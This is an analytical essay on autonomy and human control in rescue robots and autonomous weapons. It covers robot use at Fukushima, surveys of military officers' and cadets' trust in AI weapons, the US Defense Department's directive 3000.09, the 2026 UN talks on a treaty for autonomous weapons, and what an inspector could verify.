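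Ten years later, after the tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, workers sent in robots because of the radiation. They drove the robots through the reactor buildings by remote control to measure radiation and take pictures. Thick walls blocked radio, so one Japanese robot, Quince, laid a communication cable behind it. In October 2011 the cable failed, and Quince was stranded several floors up because it could not drive itself back. A modest amount of autonomy might have saved the robot, if it could have retraced its route over the stairs without a link.

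Operators had good reasons to prefer direct control in rubble. Every pile is different, and early robots couldn't reliably tell a firm surface from a loose one. A stuck robot could also block the only way in. The robots were used mainly for looking, and when a structural engineer sees a cracked beam and wants the camera to go back and tilt up, steering by hand is the simplest way to do that. But responders in 2001 had almost no autonomous alternative, so their use of remote control is weaker evidence of their preferences than it may seem.

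Robots were also used in the later clean-up at Fukushima. In August 2024, the plant's owner, TEPCO, was about to use a long telescopic device to take a first sample of melted fuel from one of the reactors. TEPCO stopped because workers had arranged the device's push pipes in the wrong order. A camera failure then caused a second delay. In November, 13 years after the accident, operators retrieved a tiny sample, still working by video from a remote control room.

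Human error caused the first of those delays, and a better gripper wouldn't have prevented it, because the mistake happened before the device moved. But the operators who rolled their robots in the Australian cave run might have avoided any damage if they had left the steering to the software. Anyone who uses records of human error to argue for autonomy would need to separate mistakes in steering from mistakes in preparation, and to count the failures that people prevented, which usually leave no record. Designers are also partly responsible for some errors, such as the order that made a Patriot launcher ready and fired it at the same time.

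### War and disaster compared

Soldiers and rescuers both work under time pressure, but a rescuer can more often stop the machine to think. A search robot that halts for a minute usually does no harm, though the delay may matter to someone who is bleeding. A missile-defense crew cannot pause an incoming missile, so doing nothing is also dangerous. A safe default is therefore much harder to design for a Patriot battery than for a robot that has lost contact in a stairwell.

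Robots lose communications in both wars and disasters. In a disaster, concrete blocks signals, but responders can lay a cable or place a relay and expect it to keep working until something breaks. In a war, an enemy deliberately jams signals, changes frequencies to keep jamming them, and hunts for the people who transmit. Military drones therefore need to act without a link more often and for longer than rescue robots do.

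An adversary also makes test results less reliable. In Zaporizhzhia, according to Tom's Hardware, defenders have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. A drone that found every propane tank in last month's trial may find none this month, or may attack something else that resembles one. Test results should carry over better to rescue work, even if no two collapses are alike, because shifting rubble and dust on lenses are not deliberate attempts to defeat the robot.

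Robots used in war and in disasters differ most in the consequences of their mistakes. A missile strike on the wrong aircraft cannot be undone, whereas a rescue robot that takes a bad turn loses time or gets stuck, and somebody can often send another. Jamming and the speed of combat make the pressure to let machines decide strongest in war, where mistakes are also hardest to undo and testing is least reliable.

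Autonomy can also cause harm in rescue. A robot that wrongly marks a room as empty may leave a person to die, and the mistake is not visible on the map.

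## What soldiers, rescuers and governments say should be left to people

Many soldiers and governments say that a person should make the decision to kill, but people may act differently when a missile seems to be coming. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve such technologies without trusting them. An army therefore can't assume that its officers trust the weapons it has bought, and officers may use weapons they say they distrust.

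### Senior officers and nine features of a weapon

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly 100 took part, according to Lushenko's earlier account for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military will choose its future generals and admirals from officers like them.

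Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. Nine features varied at random, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much it did by itself, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officer rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, from strong distrust to strong trust, and then rated eight more versions. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the ratings on average.

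He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the midpoint:

| Scenarios with | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Use for gathering intelligence | 0.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| The most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Full autonomy lowered the officers' trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, or about a third of a step on the original five-point scale. Raising civilian deaths from at most two to the highest number lowered it by 0.31, or about one and a quarter steps. The officers' trust therefore depended more on civilian deaths than on how much the weapon decided by itself.

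Some officers objected strongly to full autonomy, and one wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". But the average rating for fully autonomous technology was slightly above the midpoint, even though some of those scenarios ended with many dead civilians. The officers were less accepting of full autonomy when the machine carried out strikes. They also trusted manually operated AI less than AI that shared control with a person, so they don't seem to have wanted as much human control as possible.

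The officers' trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or France also had it. International rules, however, raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no rules, and the officers trusted US rules about as much as international ones. The survey didn't tell them what the rules required, so they may simply have wanted somebody outside the unit to check the weapon.

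Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as how to respond to a crisis. But the scenarios described a technology that the Army uses in battle, so the results seem to be better evidence about weapons and equipment. Lushenko expects the same attitudes to hold at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree rewrite the scenarios around strategic decisions.

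The officers also learned the technology's precision from the description, so the survey can't show whether they would recognise a precise machine in use.

### Cadets asked to deploy with robots

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Galliott and Wyatt, reports a 2019 survey of trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. According to The Canberra Times, the survey asked 800 trainees how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", and described several kinds of robot. Most trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the robot that had the most ability to think and act by itself. This gives some reason to doubt that junior military personnel will trust AI, which researchers often assume, as *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) points out.

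The trainees and the American officers answered different survey questions, which may explain why the trainees seem more hostile to autonomy. The officers rated their trust in a technology that someone else might be using, while the trainees imagined working beside it. A trainee could believe an armed robot was accurate and still not want to walk in front of it.

The Australian survey also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and many of the trainees have presumably been serving officers for several years. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, argue that these trainees' views are especially important because their generation will be the first to deploy autonomous systems systematically. For the same reason, it would be useful to survey them again once they have worked with such systems.

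In some of the survey's questions, Galliott and Wyatt asked what a robot should offer its human teammates. The features they listed included a way to confirm that it had understood a command and a way to find out how confident it was in its decisions. Designers can probably learn more from these questions than from one about willingness, because they can build either feature.

In another question, trainees ranked responsibility from 1, "most responsible", to 7, "somewhat responsible". A trainee who thought that someone on the list bore no responsibility had no way to express this. The scale in Nyilasy's loan studies had a similar problem.

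Attitudes may also depend on what an academy teaches. West Point chose "The Human and the Machine" as its academic focus for 2024–25, according to Defense One (2026), and Kahn and colleagues surveyed its cadets in 2025. The cadets scored nearly twice as high as the general public on knowledge of AI. Defense One suggests that the academy's efforts worked, and they may well have helped, but nobody had tested the same cadets before the year began.

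### What rescuers might answer

Soldiers' opinions may be a poor guide to rescuers' opinions, because rescuers don't have to answer for a machine that kills on purpose. One officer in Lushenko's study trusted AI more "for operations other than strikes, like humanitarian relief". This suggests that rescuers might resist AI less, but it is a soldier's view of relief work. Verhagen's firefighting study and Robinson's search trials don't show what rescuers think either, because they drew on researchers and expert robot operators.

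A useful survey of firefighters would cover decisions they actually make, such as whether a robot may mark a room as searched without a person looking at the pictures, or leave a victim it has found to look for others. Researchers could vary the robot's error rate and the number of people missing, much as Lushenko varied precision and casualties. Firefighters who generally opposed letting a robot make these decisions might accept it when two robots had to cover ten floors.

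### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase also appears in the original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security, the Pentagon divides weapons into semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous ones. The first two roughly match a human in the loop and a human on the loop. All three kinds can comply with the directive, and an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it doesn't prohibit developing any particular weapon system.

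Under Department of Defense policy, developers must test an autonomous weapon's hardware and software rigorously and under realistic conditions, and the military must set up training and procedures for each system. According to the department's summary, people who authorise or operate a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Some autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials before formal development and again before they are fielded.

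The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, such as reconnaissance drones and search robots. It also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which may include software that only recommends targets, like the program that shows an officer a new one every twenty seconds. The strike would still have to comply with the law of war, but the directive's testing rules might not apply to the software that recommended the target.

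The 2023 revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reports that it added ethical principles, a working group and a full-page flowchart of the decisions officials must make, but no major new limits. One official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. In 2026 the Australian Army's website The Cove still described the January 2023 text as US policy, which doesn't rule out a revision later that year.

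### Judgment is not the same as control

Lushenko notes that people often use "appropriate human judgment" and "meaningful human control" interchangeably. He quotes a British Ministry of Defence report that combines them, calling for "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". But a weapon could allow appropriate judgment without being under meaningful control.

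A drone might lose its link just before an ambulance pulls up beside its target. Its commander may have studied the area and decided that the risk was acceptable before launching it. That could count as an appropriate level of judgment, because the directive doesn't specify when the judgment has to happen. But if the drone can't respond to the ambulance, it fails the tracking condition for meaningful human control, however carefully the commander thought beforehand. The directive's phrase about human judgment wouldn't by itself keep such a drone out of service, though its testing rules might.

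The directive's wording also concerns what a weapon's design allows an operator to do. She may never use the time and information the design gives her, because she is exhausted or her commander counts strikes per shift. Meaningful human control depends on what she can do in those conditions.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, such as the sentence on human judgment. Some flexibility is justified, because a crew defending a ship in open water can reasonably leave more to the machine than a crew firing into a town.

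The Pentagon could keep this flexibility and be more precise by stating, for each weapon, who has to judge what, when, and with what information. Outsiders could then dispute whether that level of human judgment was appropriate. Under the present wording, they first have to find out what level the department chose.

### A mandate without the word "negotiate"

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 agreement restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties and separate protocols for particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members normally decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision.

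An earlier mandate had asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the convention's official records (United Nations, 2025). The experts agreed on these elements in September 2026. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed turning them into a treaty. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan, and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower one from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee. Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules.

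The convention's five-yearly review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with something weaker than either plan:

| | Seven states | Schialer | Agreed mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Negotiate a protocol | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |
| Time | 25 days in 2027 | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Two years |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Undecided |

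The wording in the last column comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said only that some delegations had objected to the word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, and Anews reports that a binding protocol is still possible.

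This is a small step forward from the earlier mandate, because the experts now have to produce an instrument rather than just list its elements. But they still need everyone's agreement, and the most contentious question remains open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

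The number of governments in favour of a treaty depends on what is counted. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*) and counts 130 overall. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, though such a vote commits a government to less than signing a treaty would. Under the consensus rule, none of these majorities could overcome Russia's objection.

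### The reasons governments give

The seven states wanted rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Their main argument for acting soon was that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", as Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said. Their proposal set a date for finishing the treaty but left open what the treaty would forbid. Leaving that open made the proposal easier for seven quite different governments to support, but postponed the hardest disagreements.

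The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). A Los Angeles Times reporter attributes American and Russian resistance to wanting fewer limits on developing such weapons. A better argument for guidelines would be that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and that governments can revise guidelines more easily than a treaty when the technology changes. The claim about easier revision is much less convincing if the guidelines take five years to draft.

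Russia was more openly obstructive. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that on the first day Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, and that no other state supported it. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, Russia is already using weapons that a treaty might forbid. The article also cites experts who said there was no evidence yet that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Their statement is hard to reconcile with the drone's wreckage, unless they reject the investigators' findings or define such weapons more narrowly.

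The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. One practical reason is that soldiers may not attack someone who is wounded or surrendering, and Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, doubts that the machines can recognise the signs as a person would. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) adds that the law requires attackers to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, which involves more than identifying a target correctly.

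Haines based her doubts on the technology "we are seeing", so better software could weaken them. The Red Cross also makes a moral argument that nobody should ever hand life-and-death decisions to a machine, even one that recognised surrender better than a frightened young soldier does. The two arguments could lead to different treaties, because governments that accept only the practical doubts about current technology might agree to a ban now and want to lift it later.

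Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in the 1990s. WGCU notes that the United States never ratified the landmine treaty but gradually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. These changes coincided with the treaty, but that doesn't prove the treaty caused them. Autonomous weapons would be harder to monitor than landmines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that controls whether they wait for approval.

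### What an inspector could check

Suppose an inspector has one of these drones, its software, its test records and a firing range. She could check some of the proposed requirements fairly well:

| Requirement | What she could check | What would remain a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under realistic conditions (US directive) | Whether the tests took place, and whether the drone passes them again | Whether the conditions were realistic enough |
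| Senior review of some weapons (US directive) | Whether officials signed before development and fielding | Whether they understood the weapon |
| Appropriate human judgment (US directive) | How long an operator has, what she sees and whether she can stop an attack | What level is appropriate |
| No unpredictable weapons (Red Cross) | How much the drone's behaviour varies between trials | How much variation is too much |
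| No weapons that directly target people (Red Cross) | Which objects the software attacks | Whether an occupied vehicle counts as a person |

The human-judgment requirement is the only one for which she has no idea what result would count as a failure. She could show that an operator has eight seconds and a blurred picture, and the manufacturer could reply that this is appropriate for the mission. She could fail the drone under a rule that set a minimum time or required the drone to break off when it lost its link. Such a rule might be wrong for missile defence, so governments would have to write exceptions and then argue openly about which weapons should get them.

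A ban on targeting people is easier to check if it covers only what a weapon is designed to target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the list of objects in the wrecked drone's code. But if the list contained only things such as propane tanks, the drone would have passed this narrow ban, even though it killed three people. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to ban weapons that target people in practice as well as by design. To apply that broader ban, an inspector would need to know where the owners planned to send the drone, which she couldn't find out on a firing range.
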